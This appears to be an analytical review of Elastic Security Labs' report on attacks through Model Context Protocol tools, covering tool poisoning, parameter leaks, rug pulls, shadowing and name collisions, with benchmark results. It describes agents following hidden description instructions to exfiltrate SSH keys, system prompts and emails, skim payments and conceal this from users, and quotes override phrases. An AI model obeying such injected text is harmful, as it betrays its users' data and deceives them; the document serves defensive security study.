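# Elastic Security Labs' 2025 report on attacks through Model Context Protocol tools

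## The report and how an agent reads its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted a chatbot to search a company's tickets or query its database usually wrote a connection for that one application. With MCP, the developer writes a program called an MCP server, which offers tools in a standard format. Any AI application that contains an MCP client can then fetch and use those tools. Many of these applications are agents, in which the model picks a tool, gets a result, and picks the next tool with little or no input from the user.

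This arrangement has a security problem because a model learns what a tool does from a description written by the tool's author, who may be a stranger. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, catalogues ways such a stranger can turn an agent against its user and recommends defences. All three work at Elastic, a company that sells search and security software. Its author pages list Carolina Beretta as a senior machine learning engineer, Gus Carlock as a senior data scientist and Andrew Pease as technical lead of Elastic Security Labs, the company's research group. The article is dated 19 September 2025 in the group's news feed, Elastic Security Labs' *Generative AI* (2026). The group publishes for security teams, and Pease's other work there is mostly analysis of malware and intrusions. The article suits that audience because it assumes some knowledge of Python but explains agents from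 the start.

### From a Python function to a tool definition

The first example is about as harmless as a tool can be. Using FastMCP, an open-source Python framework for building MCP servers and clients, Beretta and colleagues write a function called `add`, which takes two integers and returns their sum. Under its first line stands a short piece of documentation, "Add two numbers". One extra line above the function (a decorator, in Python's vocabulary) turns it into an MCP tool. FastMCP takes the function's name as the tool's name and the documentation as its description. From the two parameters it generates an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The developer can also attach tags, a version number and an author's name. (The code is there to illustrate and would not run as printed. Some of the quotation marks are the wrong kind for Python, and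 in one version `add` takes `num_1` and `num_2` but returns `a + b`.)

The core of a tool definition is its name, description and parameters. The June 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), also has optional fields for a display title, an output schema, and annotations about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification calls the description "human-readable", which is accurate but a little misleading, because the model is its most important reader.

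The server never sends the model the line of code that does the adding. A definition is therefore the author's description of the code, and the model ordinarily cannot compare the two. A local server runs its code on the user's machine with whatever access the user has allowed it. With a remote server, the main worry is the data that the agent sends to it.

### Two places where outside text comes in

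Beretta and colleagues break a tool call into ten steps. Their example is a user who asks for a summary of all security alerts on a machine called `web_test`. Condensed, the sequence runs like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The user makes the request, and the client sends it to the model together with the names, descriptions and parameters of the tools.
3. The model replies with a tool call, here `get_alerts` with the machine's name filled in.
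4. The client may ask the user to approve the call, depending on its design.
5. The client passes the call to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.
6. The client sends the result to the model, which turns it into an answer for the user.

Text from outside reaches the model twice, as the definition in step 2 and as the result in step 6. The server's reply in step 1 already includes the tools' descriptions, as in the sample exchange about a weather tool in the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), although in the article's account the client retrieves only their names. That version of the specification also covers listing tools in a fixed order, so that applications can reuse stored work when they repeatedly put the same tools into the model's context (the text that the model works from).

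The model receives the definitions of every enabled tool on every connected server before it chooses one, including tools it will never call. Someone who connects an agent to ten servers by ten different authors therefore lets all ten add text to the model's context before typing a prompt. By the time the user approves or rejects a particular call in step 4, the model has already read every description. The result arrives after approval, and it can contain text that the server's author did not write, such as a web page, an email, or a ticket that any member of the public could file.

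Approval is also weaker in practice than the diagram suggests. Beretta and colleagues write that users "now blanketly accept running tools". They give no figure for this, but many clients let users approve everything in advance, and it is easy to see why people do.

### Why a description can work as an order

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though neither its user nor its operator gave them. It is indirect when the text arrives in outside material, such as a malicious tool definition or a malicious tool result. The security nonprofit OWASP lists prompt injection first, as LLM01, among its risks for language-model applications.

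The weakness comes from how a language model takes in text. The operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach it as one long sequence of tokens. Applications mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this training produces only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. A programmer can send a database a query and a customer's input separately, so that the database treats the input purely as data whatever it contains, but a language model has no such separate channel. Attackers can also forge the markings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes an attack, identified by other researchers, in which the attacker plants control tokens in retrieved text and the model loses track of which role the words belong to.

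Tool descriptions are an especially hard case because they are supposed to contain instructions. A legitimate description may tell the model to write dates in a certain format, or to look up a customer's number with another tool first. A model that ignored such instructions would use its tools badly. Malicious instructions appear in the same field and have the same grammar. They differ in whether the user would want them followed, which the model has to infer, often from very little information. A filter that removed every command from tool descriptions would break many legitimate tools.

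Beretta and colleagues say that these problems did not begin with MCP. Function calling, ChatGPT's plugins and one-off connections to other software all came earlier and have many of the same weaknesses. In May 2024, Elastic Security Labs briefly raised the risk that a model treats instructions from various sources as equally important, in an article mainly about log fields and detection rules for language models. MCP probably increased the scale of the problem by making a stranger's tool very easy to install. Moving to a different protocol would not fix the underlying problem.

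### The four categories and the evidence for them

Beretta and colleagues sort the attacks into four categories. "Traditional vulnerabilities" are ordinary programming flaws in MCP servers and the software around them. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The security company Invariant Labs had already described it in an April 2025 notice. The third category covers rug pulls, in which a tool's definition or behaviour changes after the user has approved it; name collision, in which two servers offer tools with the same or similar names and the model may pick the wrong one; and "passive influence". Orchestration injection covers attacks that work through several tools, servers or agents at once.

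The report's categories work better as a checklist of tricks than as a classification in which each attack has one place. Beretta and colleagues name passive influence in their introduction and their table of categories but never define it. They most likely mean what they elsewhere call an implicit tool call, where one tool's description changes how the model uses another, since that discussion comes directly after the one on rug pulls. They group name collision with rug pulls in the table but with orchestration injection in the text. They also discuss rug pulls under the heading of tool poisoning, so the category that should hold rug pulls, name collision and passive influence has no section of its own. Part of the overlap comes from the attacks themselves, since a rug pull that rewrites a description is a way of delivering tool poisoning and can go on to exploit several tools.

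The evidence is mostly worked examples, in which Beretta and colleagues write a small malicious tool and explain what it would make an agent do. They show two of these attacks working. In one, a database tool's description makes the model answer in rhyme. In the other, a code formatter gets GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to hand over details of the user's workspace. They print three other tools without showing the attacks running: one that skims money from payments, a counterfeit file reader, and a messaging tool that collects a secret key. They also give several of the examples to a language model to demonstrate detection. Other cases come from Invariant Labs (an attack through a GitHub issue) and the security companies Zenity (one through a ticket in the project tracker Jira) and Repello AI (one through a tool for analysing Docker commands).

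The article gives no success rates. Beretta and colleagues do not say how often they tried each attack or which model the assistant used. One successful run is enough to prove that an attack is possible against a particular product, which makes it useful as a warning to security teams. It does not show whether the attack works half the time or once in two hundred attempts, or whether it would work on a newer model.

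### Ordinary flaws in MCP software

Attackers can exploit the traditional vulnerabilities without persuading a model to do anything. In command injection, a program builds an operating-system command from text it receives, and an attacker includes their own command in that text. The article's example, a tool that passes any string to the system's command line, is slightly odd because running commands is the tool's stated purpose. Beretta and colleagues also blame the decorator for trusting its input, but the fault is in the function it decorates. More typically, the vulnerable tool has a narrower purpose and is carelessly implemented. Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025) describes a notification tool from a popular server that lets an attacker put command-line syntax in the notification's details. SQL injection, the same kind of mistake with database queries, affected a Postgres server that has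 since gone out of support and a server for Amazon's Aurora DSQL database.

To show how common such flaws are, Beretta and colleagues quote figures that 43% of tested servers had command injection flaws and 30% allowed unrestricted URL fetching. A server that allows this will fetch any address a caller gives it, possibly including addresses inside a company's private network. Their link leads to the same post by Equixly, a security company, dated 29 March 2025. Equixly had assessed "some of the most popular" servers over about a month, but the post doesn't give their number or names.

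Equixly's percentages may be shares of all the flaws it found rather than shares of the servers it tested. Besides the 43% and the 30%, the post gives 22% for reading files outside the permitted folders and 5% for other problems, and the four add up to exactly 100. Shares of servers would not normally do that, because one server can easily have two of these flaws and some servers should have none. Equixly's wording refers to tested implementations, but the heading above the figures is "Vulnerability Distribution", and it seems at least as likely that they are shares of flaws. If so, the 43% is one type's share of the flaws found, not an estimate of how many servers were vulnerable.

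Later work supports the general picture but does not supply that estimate. He et al. searched the CVE database, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, for entries about MCP up to February 2026. Only 24 of the 119 records they found were about the protocol, as the acronym has other meanings in chip design and industrial control. Of these 24, 21 were rated critical or high severity. Command injection was the most common type, with seven cases, and 18 of the 24 resulted from poor input checking. These counts cover only flaws that people found and reported, so they are weak evidence about the average server. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 open-source server repositories with AI assistance and judged 4.1% of the flaws the AI flagged to be exploitable. That is a percentage of flagged flaws, so it does not contradict Equixly's 43%, but it is a good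 reason to distrust any count of raw scanner alerts.

Beretta and colleagues also cite two serious vulnerabilities. One, CVE-2025-6514, affected mcp-remote, a go-between that lets applications built for local servers reach remote ones. When mcp-remote connects, the remote server can supply the address of a login page, which mcp-remote then opens in a browser. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), a malicious server could send a specially built address that Windows would execute as a command. The article describes the outcome as arbitrary code execution and full system compromise. JFrog demonstrated full control of commands only on Windows; on macOS and Linux, an attacker could start programs but had limited control over what they did.

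CVE-2025-49596 was a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's own tool for testing servers. The Inspector includes a proxy that runs on the developer's machine and can launch programs, and it accepted requests without checking who sent them. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) explains how an attacker could exploit this. When a developer with the Inspector running visits a malicious web page, a script on the page makes the browser send a request to the proxy, which then runs the attacker's command. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot, a researcher at the security company Tenable, which put the Inspector's downloads at more than 38,000 a week.

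The article dates both disclosures to "early 2025", a few months too early. The public record for the Inspector flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), dates from 13 June, and the one for mcp-remote, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), from 9 July. Only the private reports of the Inspector flaw came earlier. Lumelsky gives 26 March for another researcher's report to Anthropic and 18 April for the one from Oligo, Lumelsky's company. Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector and version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote had fixed the flaws by the time the article appeared, and it would have helped readers if Beretta and colleagues had said so.

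Neither attack involved fooling a language model, but attackers can combine ordinary flaws with prompt injection. One vulnerability that He and colleagues examined was in Anthropic's official server for Git, the version-control system. Until a fix in December 2025, the server passed some arguments to Git without sanitizing them, so anyone who controlled the arguments could run commands on the machine. In normal use the model writes those arguments, so an attacker only had to get the model to read the right text and did not need access to the server or the client.

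## Instructions hidden in a tool's definition

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer coined the name "tool poisoning" in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, and applied it only to tool descriptions. Beretta and colleagues extend it to parameters and other metadata, and tests from the months between the two reports support the wider definition. The security company Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), because the hidden instructions can take effect before the model calls any tool.

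Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. It resembles Elastic's harmless `add` but has a third parameter, a text field called `sidenote`, which addition does not need. The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read two files before using the tool and copy their contents into `sidenote`, with a warning that the tool will not work otherwise. One file holds the MCP settings of Cursor, an AI code editor, and often contains credentials for other servers. The other is the user's private SSH key, which gives access to any machine that accepts it. The description also includes instructions to explain the mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files. In Cursor, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server.

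Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified view, and even the expanded view left out the key, so the user approved what looked like an addition. The attack worked because the model followed the hidden instructions and the client didn't show the user the key. The display is much easier to fix, but fixing it would not catch every theft. Invariant Labs point out that an attacker can also have the model encode the stolen text, and few users would recognise a key in that form.

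### A forced rhyme and a leaking formatter

The first of Elastic's two working demonstrations is a database tool that returns a fixed, short list of ice cream flavours. Its description includes an instruction to override all other instructions and present the output as a two-sentence rhyme, and the model obeys. Beretta and colleagues say that commands like "forget all previous instructions" can "easily override intended behavior", and they conclude that the embedded instruction gets past the model's usual guardrails.

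The example shows that a model will follow formatting instructions that a stranger wrote into a tool's description. Honest descriptions set formats too, and a rhyme about ice cream is harmless, so the instruction had no guardrail to get past. A test of whether a description can defeat a guardrail would need an instruction that the model otherwise refuses.

The second, more informative demonstration is a tool for tidying Python code, with an extra parameter called `context`. According to its description, the formatter needs the whole conversation, starting with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), plus details of the user's environment and a list of the available tools. When Beretta and colleagues ran it with GitHub Copilot, the model filled in the names of the files in the workspace, the operating system and command shell, a line of the user's code, and a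 list of tools that included one for running terminal commands. They describe this as a leak of part of the system prompt. That is probably fair, since coding assistants tend to get such facts from their prompts, though the printed extract reads like a paraphrase. The extract contains no passwords, but a list of tools is still useful to an attacker planning what to do next.

The formatter needs less from the model than Invariant's adding tool does. The model only has to fill in a parameter, as in any ordinary tool call, and the text it needs is already in its context, so it does not have to open a file or call a second tool. The data then goes to the malicious server as an argument of the call the user wanted.

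Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* had described a very similar attack in April 2025. Its fake spellchecker requests the entire conversation whenever the words "thank you" occur in it, on the pretext of a compliance check. The tool therefore behaves normally most of the time, and an attacker could choose a more selective trigger, such as text formatted like a bank account number. Elastic's formatter sends its data each time someone uses it, so it would be easier to notice.

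### Parameter names and the rest of the schema

Beretta and colleagues add that an attacker may not need a description at all, because a helpful model can infer what to enter from a parameter name like `summary_of_environment_details`. They don't demonstrate this, but two security companies had tested the idea four months earlier.

In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, Pearcy (2025) of HiddenLayer took another tool for adding two numbers and changed only the names of its spare parameters, leaving the description as "Add two numbers". Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in the parameters with the information their names described. Pearcy obtained the list of tools from all connected servers, the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, the conversation so far, and the system prompt. The system prompt closely matched versions that were already public, which is decent evidence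 that the model had not made it up. The client did not respond the same way every time, and Pearcy does not report how often the attack worked.

Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, used similar parameter names to extract system prompts from GPT-4o, two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3 and several finished products. They typed a fake function definition into the user's prompt, which made the user the attacker. The results therefore show that models commonly fill in parameters with suggestive names, but not that a malicious server could have exploited this in each product.

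CyberArk's contribution was to try the other fields. The schema that a server sends also contains data types, a list of required parameters, and sometimes fields that the specification does not define. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, put instructions in four places and watched what Cursor did:

- An instruction in a parameter's data type failed, because Cursor rejected the schema as invalid.
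- One in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor then refused the call because it contained an unknown parameter.
- One in an invented extra field worked.
- A parameter name that mentioned reading the user's SSH key also worked, with a clean description.

Kosman calls the general attack "Full-Schema Poisoning". The results come from single runs in one product, and both failures were caused by Cursor's format checks rather than by the model refusing.

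Elastic adds two things to earlier work on leaks through parameters. It runs the attack on GitHub Copilot, which neither company had reported testing, and it combines a suggestive parameter with a plausible reason for filling it in. Later attack research has kept that combination. *ContextLeak* (2026) instructs a language model that writes malicious tools to justify why each parameter is required and to encourage complete answers, without openly telling the agent to pick the tool. The description also remains the most convenient place for an attack. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) compares placing instructions in tool names, parameter names, default values and descriptions, and notes that only the description has room for its full natural-language template.

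### The first large measurement

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure how often tool poisoning works. It came out in August 2025, a month before Elastic's article. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each case, they gave a model a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request, and recorded which tool it tried to call. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings.

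The attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged 36.5% and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never refused openly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3% of runs. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested the kind of phrase that Elastic's claim is about. Before the malicious instruction, they added "Ignore all previous instructions" and an order to follow the text after it. In a separate test, they used a tag marking the instruction as important, as Invariant Labs had done. They report that the phrase raised the success rate by an average of 2.6 points and the tag by 2.0. Their rates for individual models suggest a gain nearer 7 points for the phrase if every setting counts equally. Even so, descriptions with neither addition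 already succeeded about a third of the time. The tag sometimes made attacks less successful. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it cut the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because the model had learned to treat that style of emphasis as suspicious.

Beretta and colleagues were therefore right that a description can steer a model, but the override command seems to contribute little. Wang and colleagues attribute success to three ingredients: a condition for when to act, the malicious action, and a plausible reason for it. Invariant's adding tool has all three. Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into descriptions. On the small model Qwen3-8b, these succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for instructions written for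 descriptions. A plausible explanation is that a simple order can work in a tool result because the model has just read it, while a description sits among many others, so an order there needs a condition for when to act. However, they tried the transfer on only one model.

They also concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Reasoning raised the rate for all four Qwen3 models. The effect of size was less consistent, since the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one. Results from 2026 make the general claim look doubtful.

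### Newer models and stricter evidence

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, published in November, ran the tools instead of only recording the calls the model requested. They connected each agent to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They planted a secret in the workspace and ran a separate server that logged anything sent to it. They tested 18 models through 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents, although one was OpenAI's plain programming interface) with 45 attack scenarios, making 9,720 combinations. The runs took place on 22–24 July 2026.

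An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, or if a request reached the logging server. By that standard, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The secret verifiably arrived in 255 runs, or just under 3%. That figure understates the danger because many of the malicious server's tools only recorded the call and were not built to forward anything.

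The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Successful attacks / valid runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

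Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Capability alone cannot explain both results. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company has invested in training its models to resist such attacks, which seems likely, though they did not test it. Open refusal is no longer rare. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the malicious call.

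The low rates may understate the risk, because the scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model. A company may have trained its model on very similar attacks. An attacker who keeps rewriting a description until it works against a particular model would probably succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

"Parameter binding", which appears to be the closest match to Elastic's `context` parameter, had the highest success rate of any attack type, at 51.9%. That rate comes from 208 runs, which implies a single scenario tried on almost every combination of model and framework, so it describes one well-made attack and could be quite different for another. Poisoned descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, a much more reliable figure because it covers 26 scenarios.

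The 36.5% and 22.9% success rates are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that tool poisoning has become a third less effective. The two studies tested mostly different models with different attacks, and they defined success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli required a dispatched call, which is stricter than recording an intention. But Wang and colleagues counted only attacks carried out through legitimate tools and recorded a failure when a model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up nearly a fifth of their failures. Under that rule, Elastic's formatter, which steals data through its own parameter, would always have counted as a failure. In the later study, calls to the malicious server's own tools make up about half of all successes.

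DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in the 2025 benchmark and 3.6% in the 2026 one, which shows how much the set-up matters. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.0% for the same model under the strictest test of all, which inspected a sandbox for real effects such as new files. Rates in that study ran from 72.3% to 99.7% across eight models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, so demanding real effects does not by itself produce low numbers. R1's 3.6% may reflect the model making few tool calls of any kind in that set-up. This remains open because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents finished their tasks without a poisoned tool present. Comparisons between models within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies.

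### Hidden text and obeyed text

Beretta and colleagues also warn about obfuscated instructions. In "ASCII smuggling", an attacker writes the instruction in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. An attacker can also encode the instruction in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and ask the model to decode it and carry it out. They say that the model still interprets the invisible characters and that the encoded version gets past simple keyword filters, but they did not test either method.

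Attackers can hide text from a reviewer. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines tool descriptions whose malicious part disappears from the approval view but still reaches the model. Getting the model to obey such text is much harder. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, invisible Unicode failed in all 209 runs. As with parameter binding, these runs apparently repeated one scenario across models and frameworks, so they are good evidence that this particular text doesn't work but weaker evidence that the method doesn't.

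*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) helps to explain the zero. Graves asked five models trivia questions that contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint about the characters, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, they still followed it only 0–11% of the time. When the system prompt also pointed out the hidden characters, some models could decode them with the tool, and in the worst cases they followed the instruction 98–100% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed it about 70% of the time with one kind of invisible character and almost never with another.

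A malicious tool description could supply the hint itself, but a reviewer would then see text about decoding hidden characters, which defeats much of the purpose of hiding them. Elastic's Base64 example has the same weakness because it opens with a plain request to decode the string and execute the result. A filter that searches for decoding requests would catch it, even though one that searches for the attacker's email address would not. Shaikh and Montaruli's figures don't measure how well Base64 works, since their encoded scenarios used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places.

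Attackers do better with disguises that leave the words readable to the model. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows one in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. A tool result contained formatting codes that turned one English sentence white on a white background. The user saw a gap, but the model read the sentence and followed it, recommending downloads from the attacker's server. Attackers can also use a foreign language, which a reviewer who reads only English might well let through. When Shaikh and Montaruli wrote the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance requirement, it succeeded 66.0% of the time. Often no disguise is necessary, because many clients do not show users the full description.

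## Tools that change after approval or act through other tools

A client that displayed every description in full would let a careful user catch many poisoned tools before approving them. It would be less use against a tool whose description changes a week later, or one with a harmless description and malicious code. Beretta and colleagues cover several attacks like these and partly run them together. The attacks differ in what the attacker has to control and in whether the agent has to call the malicious tool:

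| Attack | What the attacker controls | Does the agent have to call the malicious tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Rug pull that changes a description | A server the user has already approved | No |
| Rug pull that changes code | A server or package the user has already approved | Usually, although a local program can do harm as soon as it starts |
| Tool shadowing | The description of any connected tool | No |
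| Name collision | A tool's name, description and code | Yes |
| Orchestration injection through a malicious tool | A tool's description and parameters | Yes, in Elastic's example |
| Orchestration injection through outside data | Text that an honest tool fetches | There is no malicious tool |

### Changes after approval

Invariant Labs define a rug pull as a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. They compare this to package indexes such as the Python Package Index, where someone can upload a package and later add harmful code. Beretta and colleagues also count changes in a tool's behaviour, which makes their definition more useful, because attackers have used such a change to steal real data. Their passage on rug pulls gives no example of a change in behaviour, but a case they describe later, about a tool for analysing Docker commands, fits Invariant's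 definition. They also write that an attacker can "establish trust via a rug pull", but the attacker needs the trust first.

In a rug pull, a tool's description changes after the user has approved it. From then on, the attack is ordinary tool poisoning, so success rates for poisoned descriptions should roughly apply. Shaikh and Montaruli list rug pulls as an attack class but report no separate success rate for them.

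Beretta and colleagues say only that such changes "don't necessarily trigger a new approval flow". Schneider's guide to MCP security credits Elastic with the stronger claim that most clients do not ask for approval again, but Elastic's article does not say this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, goes further and says that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. The best evidence is about the frameworks that developers use to build agents, rather than finished applications. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the frameworks they tested and found that none compares a tool's description with the version it fetched earlier. These frameworks fetch the list of tools at most once per session, so a new description would normally take effect the next time the user starts the agent.

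An MCP server can send a notice when its tools change, which prompts the client to fetch the list again. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* points out that this only keeps the client's copy up to date, and that the specification does not require the client to ask the user for fresh approval. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that MCP's Python software development kit did not implement the notice, so a changed description could reach the model without the client being notified. This gap is worth fixing, but the fix would mainly help honest servers, because malicious ones can choose not to send the notice.

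The maintainers of the MCP development kit made much the same point when they rejected a report about rug pulls from Shaikh and Montaruli. They said the protection is the host application's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that such a notification is no protection, but the review happens after the model has read the new description, and it depends on the user spotting something wrong in a kind of call they may have approved many times.

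Schneider points out that the operator of a remote server can return a different tool description at any time. A local server usually changes through a package update, which gives the user a chance to inspect the new version, though Schneider thinks few people do.

In the best-known real case, which involved a local package, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, had started sending a hidden copy of every message to its developer. The first 15 versions were clean, and the only change in version 1.0.16 was one added line of code that sent the copies. The package was published on the npm package index. Postmark had nothing to do with it and had not yet published its own MCP server there.

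The agent called an email tool, and the tool's own code sent both the email and an extra copy, so the attack didn't depend on deceiving a model. A user who reread the tool's description after every update would have found no sign of the extra copy. This makes the attack a rug pull by Elastic's definition but not by Invariant's.

Koi's account probably overstates how long the developer spent building trust and how many people the theft affected. It describes a tool that developers had come to depend on, with 1,500 downloads a week. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the 15 clean versions took about two days. The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day also relies on a guess that a fifth of a week's downloads were organisations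 actively using the package. The malicious version came out two days before Elastic's article, so Beretta and colleagues had little chance to include it.

Elastic Security Labs could have included a flaw in Cursor that researchers at the security company Check Point had published on 5 August. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor remembered a user's approval of an MCP server by the server's name alone. A project's settings file can list each server's name and the command that starts it. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with one that opened a connection to the attacker's machine. Cursor then ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without requesting approval again.

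Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, on 29 July 2025. Charikov and colleagues found that any change to a server's settings, even one added space, now triggers a new approval request. So a client can feasibly ask for approval again. But the fix covers the settings file, not the tool descriptions that a server sends. A remote server can rewrite those descriptions without changing its entry in the file.

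It is unclear how common rug pulls are. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, looked for them in July 2026 as part of a wider audit that confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and actively tested 414. The test requested a server's list of tools, requested it again after 30 seconds or after calling one of the tools, and flagged the server if the tools had changed without the official notice. Padilla reports signs of some form of tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers (11%), but does not say how many were rug pulls.

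Even a separate figure would have been hard to interpret. Padilla describes comparing tool names and a fingerprint of each tool's schema, which might miss a change to the description alone. A server would pass if it waited a week to change its tools or changed them only for selected users. A harmless server might fail because it offers extra tools after a certain call. The audit also left out local servers like postmark-mcp, and Padilla says the counts for each type of problem are estimates from automated checks.

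### Changing how the agent uses another tool

Elastic's example of tool shadowing is `daily_quote`, a tool that returns an inspirational quote. Its description also contains an instruction for the model to add a hidden 0.5% fee whenever it uses `transaction_processor`, a separate payment tool. The model is to redirect the fee to the attacker's account without logging this or telling the user. The attack can work even if nobody asks for a quote. Beretta and colleagues place the example under rug pulls, although `daily_quote` does not change after approval.

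Beretta and colleagues say that the description makes the model "silently modify" the payment tool. The tool itself stays the same, but the model fills in its arguments differently, which limits what the attacker can do. If the tool accepts one amount and one recipient, a single call cannot split off a fee, so the model would have to make a second payment. The model also cannot stop the payment server from keeping its own log. Beretta and colleagues do not show the payment tool's parameters or run the attack, so it is hard to tell whether it would succeed in that form.

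Invariant Labs ran its attack in Cursor, which it connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included an instruction to send all emails to a certain address "to prevent proxying issues" and to write the real recipient in the body of the message. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead and didn't mention the change. The attacker's address appeared in the arguments of the tool call, so a user who read them would have caught it.

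This is worse when combined with a rug pull. The user approves a harmless addition tool, its description changes later, and from then on the log shows only calls to the trusted email tool. Schneider recounts a similar demonstration from 2025, in which a "random fact of the day" tool changed its description after approval and sent out a user's whole message history through a legitimate messaging server.

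Measured success rates for shadowing vary a lot. In the MCPTox benchmark, which counted only attacks carried out through legitimate tools, descriptions that altered another tool's parameters succeeded 46.7% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli found a 13.9% success rate for "semantic shadowing", apparently from one scenario repeated across models and frameworks. They also cite an 84.2% success rate for MCP-ITP, a system that automatically writes poisoned descriptions for tools the agent never calls. The differences probably come mostly from how the attacks were worded and which models were tested. In Shaikh and Montaruli's most successful attacks, the description named a legitimate tool, gave a destination for the data, and offered a reason for sending it.

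### Two tools with the same name

Beretta and colleagues illustrate a name collision with a fake copy of `read_text_file`, a tool from a common file server that opens only files in folders the user has allowed. The copy is described as a secure replacement that checks every path and keeps a record for compliance, but its code would skip the check.

That description reads like slightly pushy marketing and contains no hidden instruction for a reviewer to find. It would be fine if it were true. Finding the fault requires reading the code, which most users of a remote server can't do. Beretta and colleagues show a language model flagging several of their other malicious tools, but they include no such result for this one.

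A file reader is a little odd as a choice. A malicious local server already runs on the user's machine, so unless something confines it, it can open files without waiting for the agent to pick its tool. A remote server cannot open the user's files. An attacker would gain more by copying a tool that receives valuable data from the model, such as one for sending email or making payments.

Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, stops with an error when two servers offer tools with the same name. Fourteen of the study's 45 scenarios reused a legitimate tool name, so in 250 runs the attack failed before it reached a model. Pydantic AI's attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 22.9% overall and between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine other frameworks.

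The whole advantage seems to come from those 250 runs. Without them, attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded in 123 of 492 valid runs, or 25%, which is about the same as elsewhere. The set-up may also exaggerate the gap. In five of the other frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version whenever names clashed, because the software would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two. The models in those runs never had to choose between a real tool and a false one, so the results do not show how often a model picks the wrong one.

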